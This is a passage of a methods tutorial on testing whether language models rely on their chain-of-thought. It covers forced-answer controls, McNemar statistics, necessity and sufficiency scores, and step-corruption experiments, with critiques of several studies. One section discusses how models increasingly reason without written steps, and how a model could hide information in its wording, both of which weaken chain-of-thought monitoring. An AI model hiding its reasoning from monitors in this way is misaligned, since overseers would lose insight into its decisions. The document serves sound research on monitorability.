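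McNemar's test uses this fact. Its statistic is

χ² = (gained − lost)² ÷ (gained + lost) = (56 − 6)² ÷ (56 + 6) = 2,500 ÷ 62 = 40.3.

If there were no real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of experiments and reach 40.3 in about two in ten billion, so chance is not a serious explanation. The size of the effect is more informative than this probability. The gain is 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 32.

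The model samples its text, so some results would change if the experimenter ran the same condition twice. This random variation could explain the six lost problems, so they don't show that the prefix did harm. It also accounts for some of the 56 gains. The test allows for this because random changes are equally likely to be gains or losses.

The total for the shuffled prefix, 126 against 120, is harder to interpret, because totals don't show how many individual results changed. If the model gained six problems and lost none, the exact probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 2 ÷ 2⁶, or about 3%. If it gained 20 and lost 14, the χ² statistic is 1.06, and the probability of a difference at least that large by chance is about 30%. The experimenter should therefore save the result of every problem in every condition. When fewer than about 25 results change, the exact binomial calculation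 is safer than the χ² formula.

The model succeeds about 60% of the time by solving the problem afresh. Extra length and the look of reasoning didn't visibly raise that rate, and the prefix's vocabulary alone added a few points at most, so most of the 25-point gain must come from the prefix's ordered content. The comparison can't show whether the model used the prefix on the 114 problems it solved both times.

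### The controls on five open models

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran all three controls on five open-weight models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions from 14 subject areas with up to ten options each.

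Each model first wrote a complete chain for every question. The experimenters cut the chain at 10% intervals by token count, put each prefix back into the reasoning section, closed the section and read the probabilities of the answer letters at the next token. This forced a single-token answer, and the matching baseline was the direct answer. For the Qwen models, they inserted a sentence about limited time before closing the section, but leaving it out gave similar results. They did three runs and kept the chains that ended in wrong answers, so selecting successful runs did not inflate the results.

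Accuracy rose as the models saw more of their own chains, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. With the whole chain, accuracy was 18.1 to 33.1 points higher than when the models answered directly. It was also 14.5 to 34.7 points higher than with random tokens, 16.3 to 50.5 points higher than with swapped chains, and 13.1 to 30.5 points higher than with shuffled chains. The table gives the results for whole chains, and its last four columns show the change from the direct answer in percentage points.

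| Questions and model | Direct answer | Whole chain | Own chain | Random | Swapped | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | 54.4% | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 49.0% | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-14B | 38.4% | 62.5% | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6% | 65.7% | +25.1 | −0.2 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 73.1% | +30.8 | −3.9 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
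| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | 69.7% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 61.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | 76.6% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 74.6% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B | 46.4% | 79.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

In these models, random tokens changed accuracy by about four points at most, and by less than two on the much larger MMLU-Pro set. The added length alone therefore accounts for little or none of the gain.

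Swapped chains lowered scores substantially on MMLU-Pro, probably because a chain for another question often favours a particular answer letter. Using a swapped chain as the control therefore exaggerates the benefit of the real chain here. GPT-OSS-20B scored 50.5 points higher with its own chain than with a swapped one, but its own chain raised its score by only 32.1 points, and the swapped chain lowered it by the other 18.4.

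The shuffled chains, the most interesting control, kept between about a quarter and a third of the gain in every model on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, the share ranged from almost nothing for GPT-OSS-120B to 39% for Qwen3-4B. Ballon and colleagues call the remaining benefit modest and conclude that most of the gain comes from meaningful content specific to the question. That is a fair reading of the totals, but a third is not negligible. A shuffled chain also still contains every mention of the answer letter from the original, so a model could find the answer by picking the letter that occurs most often.

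A complete chain usually states its conclusion, and a model that just copies that answer would beat all three controls. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models read their chains than that they follow the steps.

The study found that every advantage of the real chains over the controls was significant in McNemar's test. If there were no real effect, differences this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. These probabilities are somewhat too small because the test treated the three runs on each question as separate pairs, although the three direct answers are nearly identical because they involve no sampled reasoning. The effects are so large that the conclusion would surely survive a test that counted each question once. In a large sample, however, even a small difference can be significant. The pooled MMLU-Pro data contain 36,096 pairs, and a drop of 0.8 points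 after random tokens passes the same threshold.

The gains are also net figures, since some questions went from a right direct answer to a wrong answer after the full chain. This happened on 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Confidence would have been a poor substitute for accuracy because it rose along the chain for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Showing the model more of its chain on a given question raised accuracy on average. Without this intervention, longer reasoning would have appeared to hurt accuracy, since longer chains went with lower accuracy across questions. That correlation most likely arose because hard questions lead models to write more.

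### A formatting fault in the readout

Qwen3-8B was the only model whose accuracy fell substantially between 90% of the chain and the whole chain, and it finished below the smaller Qwen3-4B on both sets of questions. Ballon and colleagues traced this to formatting. In about 27% of its runs, the model produced a LaTeX command for boxing an answer, although the instructions asked for a single letter.

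On MMLU-Pro, 68.3% of the boxed cases ended with the answer A, compared with 11.4% of the others. Accuracy was 33.6% in the boxed cases and 71.6% in the others. This is probably because the model was about to open the box and write the letter inside it. After a complete chain, the model gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than answer letters, which closely matches the share of boxed cases. The readout covered only the letters, so it probably compared small leftover probabilities, of which A's happened to be the largest.

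The fault made the chain look less useful than it was. Among the cases without a box, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than Qwen3-4B. An experimenter can catch this kind of fault by recording how much probability falls outside the permitted answers, checking whether one option appears too often, and letting the model write a few more tokens in a sample of cases.

### Filler text and paraphrase

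Lanham and colleagues used a precursor of the random-token control in 2023 to test whether a chain helps only because it gives the model more computation before it answers. If so, the reasoning that produces the answer could be hidden, and the written steps could play no part in it. They replaced the chain with a row of identical tokens, each consisting of a space and three dots. The rows ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest chain collected for that question, in steps of five tokens.

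The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly with longer rows of dots, and the experimenters suggest that such text was too unlike the model's training data. Ballon and colleagues got much the same result using random tokens with newer models and far longer chains. They also separated the effect of style from that of vocabulary, and found that part of the benefit remains when the argument is removed. Both studies' results apply only to the models tested. An experimenter should repeat the control for each new model, because a more capable one might make better use of meaningless tokens.

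Lanham and colleagues also tested the opposite change, keeping the meaning but altering the words. A model might encode useful information in its wording or punctuation that human readers would miss. To check for this, they had a language model reword the beginning of a chain and let the original model write the rest. Accuracy was similar, which is evidence that the particular phrasing was not what made the chains useful.

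A paraphrase can change more than the phrasing. In the example that Lanham and colleagues print, the original ends by naming the correct choice, and the paraphrase omits that sentence. A paraphrase control therefore needs a check that the steps and numbers are unchanged. A light rewording can also preserve a code in the order of the ideas, so similar accuracy after paraphrasing makes hidden codes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

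### How a high baseline hides use

Suppose the model in the invented example receives 200 easier problems and solves 194 of them without a prefix. A correct prefix can add at most six correct answers, or three percentage points. If the model solves five of those six with the prefix but fails one problem it had solved without it, the exact test gives a probability of 22%. The experimenter then can't distinguish the effect from chance, even though the model may have taken its numbers from the prefix in all 200 runs.

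A small gain near the ceiling is therefore not evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. Reporting the gain as a share of the largest possible gain helps. In the original example, the gain was 50 of a possible 80 problems, or 62.5%. On the easier set it was four of a possible six, a similar share, but six problems are too few for the share to mean much. It is better to use harder problems, or altered prefixes that would lead a model to a different answer if it used them.

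Lanham and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their model's answers depended most on its chain of thought in the two tasks where it did worst without one. The researchers suggest that doing poorly without written reasoning may make a model rely on it more.

### Models solve harder problems without written reasoning

The ceiling is becoming a bigger problem for forced answers because new models can do more before they write anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems have weakened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than they had anticipated.

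The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports results from AISI's mathematics tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not measurements of how long the model took, and they can't be converted into an accuracy score on another set of questions. But such a large increase means many problems that once required written reasoning no longer do.

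In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. Models did better when their base model, the version before it is trained into an assistant, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some changes to the architecture also helped. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through the chain to become harder as models improve.

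The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends its internal states through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation for each written token. The post treats better prediction as the cause of better unwritten reasoning. A correlation across models can't establish this alone, because better models usually differ in several ways, but the OpenAI results point in the same direction.

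In an invented example, an older model solves 60 of 200 problems when it answers directly and 180 after its whole chain, a gain of 60 percentage points. A newer model solves 150 directly and 190 after its chain, a gain of 20 points. The smaller gain shows that the newer model needs the chain on fewer of these problems. It doesn't show how the model reaches its answers when it does write a chain, since a model that can multiply without written steps may still copy the product from its chain.

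A model with a higher direct-answer score can still gain more from its chain. In Ballon and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS-120B had a higher direct-answer score than GPT-OSS-20B on both sets of questions and also gained more, because both models started far below the ceiling. A baseline measured on one model is no guide to another, so the experimenter has to measure the direct answer on the same model and the same problems, and replace the problems when the score gets too high.

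### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

The comparisons so far have treated the prefix as a whole. A single step is necessary if the model's answer changes when the step is missing, and sufficient if the model reaches the same answer with that step alone.

The pen chain shows why a low necessity score is hard to interpret. Removing "12 × 8 = 96" leaves "96 − 15 = 81", which still gives the answer, and if the second step is removed instead, the model can do the subtraction itself. Neither step is necessary, even for a model that uses every number in the full chain.

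Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied both ideas to 16 models. They asked each model to reason step by step and split its response into sentences. Then they removed one sentence at a time, and also presented each sentence by itself. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recovered it alone. They combine the two into a single score:

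score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

The paper's example is a chain of six steps. Removing a step changes the answer for two of the six (0.33), and one step is sufficient alone, which leaves five of six that are not (0.83). The score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

Basu and Chakraborty's study bears on the same question but is not a forced-decoding test. They put the question and the remaining sentences of the shortened chain in a new prompt, rather than in the model's own turn, and asked for an answer "based on this reasoning". A model may treat text from a user differently from text it appears to have written itself. Basu and Chakraborty prove that their measure captures causal effects, but the proof assumes that the model treats the shortened text as a genuine reasoning chain, and the prompts don't ensure that it does.

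The new prompt also keeps the question. In the sufficiency test for sentiment, the model sees one sentence of reasoning and the whole film review, then classifies the review as positive or negative. It can do this from the review alone, so a high sufficiency score may show only that the review is easy to classify without the written reasoning.

The scores varied enormously. Here are four of the models on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

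| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews is decorative and that o4-mini's is genuine, and they credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the difference. The o4-mini figures are suspect. A review is either positive or negative, so even a model that guessed would recover the original answer from a single step about half the time, far more often than the reported sufficiency of 1.6%. Most likely, many replies contained no answer the script could read. If the script counted those replies as changed answers, they would raise necessity and lower sufficiency,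 which is the pattern the study calls genuine reasoning.

The script can greatly affect the results. On a news-classification task in the study, the script's first version searched for category names in a fixed order and often picked up a passing mention of "world", so Claude Opus appeared to have 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. Correcting the script changed these figures to 86% and 3.5%.

Kimi-K2.5's baseline has a similar problem. On mathematics it scored 2% with direct prompting and 96% with a chain, while hardly any single step was necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that the chain helps but its steps are interchangeable. Kimi also scored between 0% and 3% on the reviews without a chain, where guessing would give about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. However, a model that can't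 tell good reviews from bad ones would still be right about half the time, so missing or unreadable answers are a better explanation. That makes the 94-point gain on mathematics doubtful too. A baseline well below chance is a reason to read the raw replies before computing any gain.

Basu and Chakraborty consider that a model could reason properly through several redundant routes and so show low necessity. They argue that if it has *k* independent routes, removing one step can break at most one of them, so necessity can't exceed 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. But the inequality sets 1,000 as the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because the second still delivers the answer when the first breaks. The pen chain is an example, and its second route can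 be the question itself.

A forced-decoding version of the test would put the shortened chain in the model's reasoning section and leave out everything after the removed step, since later steps often repeat its result. This compares two prefixes that differ by one step. If the model continues freely, it can write the missing step again, which would make almost any step look unnecessary. Forcing the answer prevents this, but it also makes a step look necessary whenever the model needed a few more tokens to finish the calculation.

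## Damaging one step of a correct chain

Altering a step is a more precise test than removing it, because it gives the model a specific wrong value. The experimenter keeps a correct prefix, changes one step, cuts everything after it and lets the model continue. In the pen problem, "12 × 8 = 96" becomes "12 × 8 = 98".

### What a model can do with a mistake

| Continuation | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
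| 98 − 15 = 83 | 83 | Error propagation: the model follows the mistake to a wrong answer |
| Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, so 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 | Self-correction: the model explicitly notices the mistake and repairs it |
| 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 | Silent bypass: the model neither mentions nor follows the mistake |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | 71 | An unrelated slip |

Only an answer of 83 is good evidence that the model used the altered step. The experimenter should therefore work out beforehand which answer the mistake leads to and count that answer separately from other wrong ones.

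Multiple-choice options can hide the effect of an inserted mistake. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, a mistake led the model to 6%, which was not an option, and it chose 4.67%. The option nearest to 6% was 7.2%, the correct answer. If the model had chosen that, the run would have counted as unaffected.

The mistake should also look like something the model might have written. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to write the damaged chains, with instructions to make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible calculation, avoid words such as "mistake" that would reveal it, and stop right after the error. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) kept only edits that changed the length by at most two tokens and did not make the text much less probable under the model. Such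 precautions reduce the risk that the model reacts to odd wording, but a study of addition discussed later found that even a natural-looking edit can change how the model computes the rest.

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. They had a language model rewrite one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake, and then the original model wrote the rest of the chain and answered. As with early answering, the score is zero if the answer never changes. It was 0.52 for the AQuA algebra problems and 0.31 for LogiQA, but only 0.07 for the easier set of grade-school science questions. The scores count changed answers, whether for better or worse. The model also sampled each new ending at random, so some answers would have changed even without the inserted mistake.

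### Error propagation on three benchmarks

Jia and Mu published a much larger version of the test in September 2026. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They took questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and kept 7,691 that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.

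On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator. On the other two benchmarks, they inserted misleading text that asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, drew a false analogy or denied a premise. They placed the damage a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain. This produced 21,238 continuations.

Error propagation was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that the chain goes from "decorative" to "load-bearing" as a task gets harder for the model. They repeated the experiment on two other models. The table gives the error propagation rate, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

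| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, with lower accuracy and more error propagation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, differs from both. It had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, yet it rarely followed the mistakes. Jia and Mu attribute this resistance to training that taught the model to check its own work. However, they damaged the numbered steps that come after the model's reasoning section. If the undamaged reasoning section stayed in the text above, the model could instead have copied the right result from it.

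### Telling self-correction from silent bypass

Comparing an answer with the key is enough to identify a wrong one, but a right answer also has to be classified as self-correction or silent bypass. Jia and Mu first used keywords such as "wait" and "actually" to do this. This failed because some of the inserted text contained those words, and because the model often computed with the right number without using any such word. They then had a language model, Claude Haiku, judge the continuations.

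The judge's labels depended heavily on its prompt. Jia and Mu had it label the 15,336 continuations with right answers under four versions of the prompt, and the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The rate of error propagation stayed the same only because they did not give the judge the continuations with wrong answers.

Much of the disagreement concerns cases like this one, where the altered step gives "not(True)" as true, but the model continues with the correct value, false. This counted as an implicit correction under the main prompt, but it is silent bypass under the definitions in the table above because the model never mentions the mistake.

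Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them but with the published labels on only 76.0%. Of 119 continuations published as self-correction, they labelled 86 as silent bypass. The published MMLU figures (41.5% silent bypass and 36.3% self-correction) therefore overstate how often Gemma noticed the mistakes. Labels from a stricter prompt, which required an explicit correction, matched the human labels 84% of the time, so that prompt is the better choice for anyone repeating the experiment.

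The human labels also showed that the scoring program miscounted wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard, because it sometimes took a stray letter "A" from the text as the model's answer. In the randomly drawn part of Jia and Mu's sample, the program found error propagation in 11 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations, while the human labellers found it in 6. This fault makes the 40.9% figure look too high. For MMLU, the human count was 4 of 27, but the samples are too small to show a difference between the two benchmarks.

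### Would the model have failed anyway?

Jia and Mu count every wrong answer as error propagation, whatever caused it. This matters most on hard tasks, where a model often answers incorrectly even when no step has been damaged. They kept only questions that the model had once answered correctly, but one correct answer doesn't show that the model can answer that question reliably.

The researchers regard their comparison between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, an accuracy of 36% means that it knew about 15% of the answers and guessed another 21% correctly. About 59% of the right answers that passed the filter would then be lucky guesses, compared with less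 than 3% in psychology. Almost any disturbance could turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer, so the gap between the subjects may have little to do with reliance on the chain.

A control can separate the two explanations. The experimenter also continues from the undamaged prefix and subtracts:

cost of the damage = success rate after the undamaged prefix − success rate after the damaged prefix.

With these invented figures, the damage costs the same on both sets of problems, although the share of wrong answers differs tenfold:

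| Problems | Success, undamaged | Success, damaged | Wrong after damage | Cost of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 96% | 4% | 2 points |
| Hard | 62% | 60% | 40% | 2 points |

Models often fail even when they continue from an undamaged prefix. In the regeneration experiment by Iwase and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B went wrong about a third of the time when it resumed its own successful runs on hard science questions. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows how to measure such a baseline at many points along a chain. The experiment took ten prefixes from each of several failed chains by Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, generated 16 continuations from each prefix with nothing inserted, and compared their success rate with that of runs from the question alone. In the chains shown, success was high after early prefixes and then dropped sharply. Without this baseline, an experimenter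 who damaged a step after such a drop would blame the damage for failures that were already likely.

Jia and Mu report no undamaged control, but they would have learned little from one. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so continuing from the undamaged prefix would have reproduced the original run, including its right answer, apart from rounding differences. With greedy decoding, the useful control is a harmless edit at the same place, such as a correct step in different words. Like the damage, this edit changes the text the model continues from, but it adds no mistake.

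### A correct step and a wrong step compared

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) comes close to this control. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took correct chains from nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They edited each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, removed the text after the edit, and sampled eight continuations from the same model. Including those for further science and logic problems, they collected about 2.9 million continuations.

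The study used seven interventions. Two should do no harm: adding a correct step written by another model and paraphrasing the chain so far. Another two add noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three could mislead the model by adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

The correct step and the wrong step came from the same outside model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the mistake. The table gives success rates on mathematics after an edit 10% of the way through the chain.

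| Model | After a correct step | After a wrong step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | −3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | −1.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | −1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | −0.6 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | −0.2 |
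| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9% | 93.8% | +1.9 |

The smallest model failed 18.4% of the time after a wrong step and 14.9% of the time after a correct step, which served as the control. So about four-fifths of the failures after a wrong step would probably have happened anyway. Without the control, these would look like error propagation too.

The control also changes how to read the effect of position. Jia and Mu found that error propagation fell from 33.5% for early damage to 22.5% for late damage, and concluded that later steps have less influence. In von Recum and colleagues' data, the smallest model's success after a wrong step rose from 81.6% at the earliest position to 93.3% at the latest. After a correct step, it rose almost as much, from 85.1% to 96.2%. Most of this rise is therefore not caused by the mistake, but by the fact that a model that resumes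 later has less left to do and so fewer chances to go wrong.

Some of the supposedly wrong steps may have been correct, which would make recovery look easier than it is. In the printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step says that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem. Lanham and colleagues found that at least 80% of the mistakes they generated were plausible, so their experiment may have had a similar problem. An experimenter should check a sample of the damaged steps by hand before trusting a high recovery rate.

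### Does difficulty make models rely on the chain?

Jia and Mu applied both types of damage to GSM8K and to multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task in which the model evaluates a long expression. They compared the two tasks to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of damage.

| Damage | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
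| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

This comparison is better evidence for their claim than the MMLU subjects are. On the harder task, misleading text serves as a rough control, because it also disturbs the chain, but Gemma then answered wrongly only 18.6% of the time. Unless altered numbers are far more disruptive for some other reason, most of the 64.5% must come from the model using them. Llama shows a similar contrast between tasks when numbers and operators are altered, with about 12% on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic.

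The sixteenfold rise in the first row is somewhat inflated because 78% of the numerical edits on GSM8K were operator swaps, which led to a wrong answer only 2.6% of the time. Changed numbers did so 8.6% of the time, and using that rate instead would make the rise about 7.5-fold. When Jia and Mu changed numbers by one, the rates were 6.1% on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. On any of these figures, Gemma follows altered numbers far more often in multistep arithmetic than in grade-school word problems.

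The table also shows that the type of damage can make a large difference, as it does on multistep arithmetic (46 points). Jia and Mu nevertheless report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of explained deviance and the type of damage for 0.8%. Deviance measures how poorly a statistical model's predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. Adding the type of damage to their statistical model reduced the deviance by 29.4, adding difficulty reduced it by a further 3,567.0, and adding the interaction between the two by another 13.8. The 98.8% is 3,567.0 divided by the sum of the three reductions.

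That sum is only the deviance that the statistical model explains. The total can be estimated from the published rates, which imply that about 24.6% of the 28,584 continuations in this analysis had wrong answers:

total deviance = −2 × 28,584 × (0.246 ln 0.246 + 0.754 ln 0.754) ≈ 31,900.

The explained part is about 3,610, or 11% of the total, so difficulty and the type of damage together leave about 89% of the variation between continuations unexplained. A low share is common for yes-or-no outcomes, but the 98.8% still does not mean that difficulty almost fully determines error propagation.

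The measure of difficulty is also crude. It ranks each continuation only by its benchmark, from GSM8K at the bottom through MMLU and the rest of BIG-Bench Hard to multistep arithmetic at the top. Any other difference between the benchmarks, including the scoring fault and the share of lucky guesses, therefore counts as difficulty. The top rank is questionable too, because misleading text led to wrong answers less often on multistep arithmetic (18.6%) than on MMLU (22.3%). When Jia and Mu entered difficulty before the type of damage, the shares moved to 96.7% and 2.9%, so the order of entry is a smaller problem.

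Varying difficulty within one kind of task avoids many of these problems. Lanham and colleagues had models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and compared each answer with the one the same model gave without a chain. The chain changed the answer more often on harder sums and less often for larger models. This comparison measures how much writing a chain helps or hurts the model, not whether the model would follow a damaged step. Together with the results of altering numbers in multistep arithmetic, it is good evidence that difficulty is one cause of reliance on the chain, at least in arithmetic.

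### How reasoning models recover

Most models in the study by von Recum and colleagues recovered from most interventions, with some large exceptions. EXAONE-Deep-32B solved only 48.7% of mathematics runs when an unrelated chain began 10% of the way through. QwQ-32B solved 96.6% under the same intervention, but only 76.5% when a Wikipedia paragraph appeared near the end. Both models recovered almost perfectly from wrong steps, so text that changed the subject harmed them more than a mistake about the problem did.

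The larger models also recovered from repeated damage. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

The models often reacted to an edit with phrases such as "Wait, no" or "Let me refocus". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in runs that reached the right answer.

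They describe doubt as a central mechanism of recovery. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. The share of problems with at least five right answers out of eight rose by 20.5 points after an unrelated chain at the earliest position, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step. The second increase was small partly because the larger models already recovered from nearly all wrong steps. Even so, the experiment supports the claim about doubt much more strongly for unrelated chains than for wrong steps.

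Paraphrasing suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. It reduced the share of subsequent sentences expressing doubt to 7.6% and lowered success more consistently than any other intervention. But the paraphrase replaced the entire chain up to that point, not just one step, and a second model classified 2% to 8% of the paraphrases as changing the meaning. The errors may have resulted from the drop in doubt, or the new wording may have caused both.

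Recovery can make the chain longer. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote chains 9% to 32% longer than the originals, not counting the inserted text. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote chains 390% longer, but its chains also grew by 404% after a correct step, so the mistake can't be the reason. Across the other eight models, the average increase was about 16% after a wrong step and 6% after a correct one, so the mistake added roughly a tenth of the original length. Inserting Wikipedia text lengthened chains far more, by 53% to 665%.

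### Why recovery does not show that the chain was unused

Jia and Mu write that on easy tasks "the model ignores its own reasoning", which is a stronger claim than their results support. A right answer after a damaged step shows only that the mistake did not determine the answer. The model may still have read the step, and it may have relied on the rest of the chain.

A damaged step can change the reasoning without changing the answer. Self-correction is the clearest example, because a model can't write "12 × 8 is 96, not 98" unless the 98 has affected what it writes. Models also express more doubt and write at greater length after wrong steps, which are further signs of this effect.

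Silent bypass is more ambiguous. A model that reaches 81 after "12 × 8 = 98" may have gone back to the question or multiplied the 12 and 8 in the damaged step itself. In a longer chain, it may also have used earlier steps that were still correct. Models do go back to the question during forced continuation. In Jia and Mu's example of self-correction, the model refers to what "the problem says". One of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested also went back to the wording of the problem in response to an invented fact.

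A no-prefix baseline helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose that a model solves 60% of a set of problems without a prefix, 85% after a correct half-chain and 80% after the same half-chain with one wrong step. The damaged prefix still raises success by 20 points over the baseline, so the model must be benefiting from the text around the mistake. Counting only how often the error propagates would miss this benefit, and the chain would seem hardly to matter because the model recovers from most of the damage.

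In one experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model write a chain and another continue it after the edit. Recovery depended far more on the ability of the model that continued the chain than on which model had written it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1%, barely more than the 65.3% it managed with its own chains. A high recovery rate may therefore reflect a model's skill at solving the problem more than how it treats written reasoning.

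Recovery from an inserted mistake also does not show that a model would catch its own mistakes. In Iwase and colleagues' printed examples, a model that resumed its own flawed chain continued with the same faulty reasoning. A model's own mistake was already a likely output for it, whereas an inserted mistake often contradicts what it would have written.

### Measuring the damage in the model's confidence

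A count of right and wrong answers misses damage that makes a model less confident but doesn't change its answer. Ye and colleagues designed a finer measure, called normalized logit difference decay. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They force an answer after the clean chain and after a chain that ends with the damaged step, and compute

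margin = (logit of the right answer − highest logit of any other token) ÷ *S*,

score = (clean margin − damaged margin) ÷ |clean margin| × 100.

Suppose 81 leads the next-best token by 4 after the clean chain and by 1 after the damaged one, with *S* = 1. The score is (4 − 1) ÷ 4 × 100 = 75. If 81 instead trails by 2 after the damaged chain, the score is 150. A score above 100 means that the right answer no longer leads, and a negative score means that the damage increased its lead.

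The constant *S*, the typical spread of the model's logits, has no effect on the score because it divides both margins and cancels out. Ye and colleagues include it to make models comparable, but any comparability comes from dividing by the clean margin.

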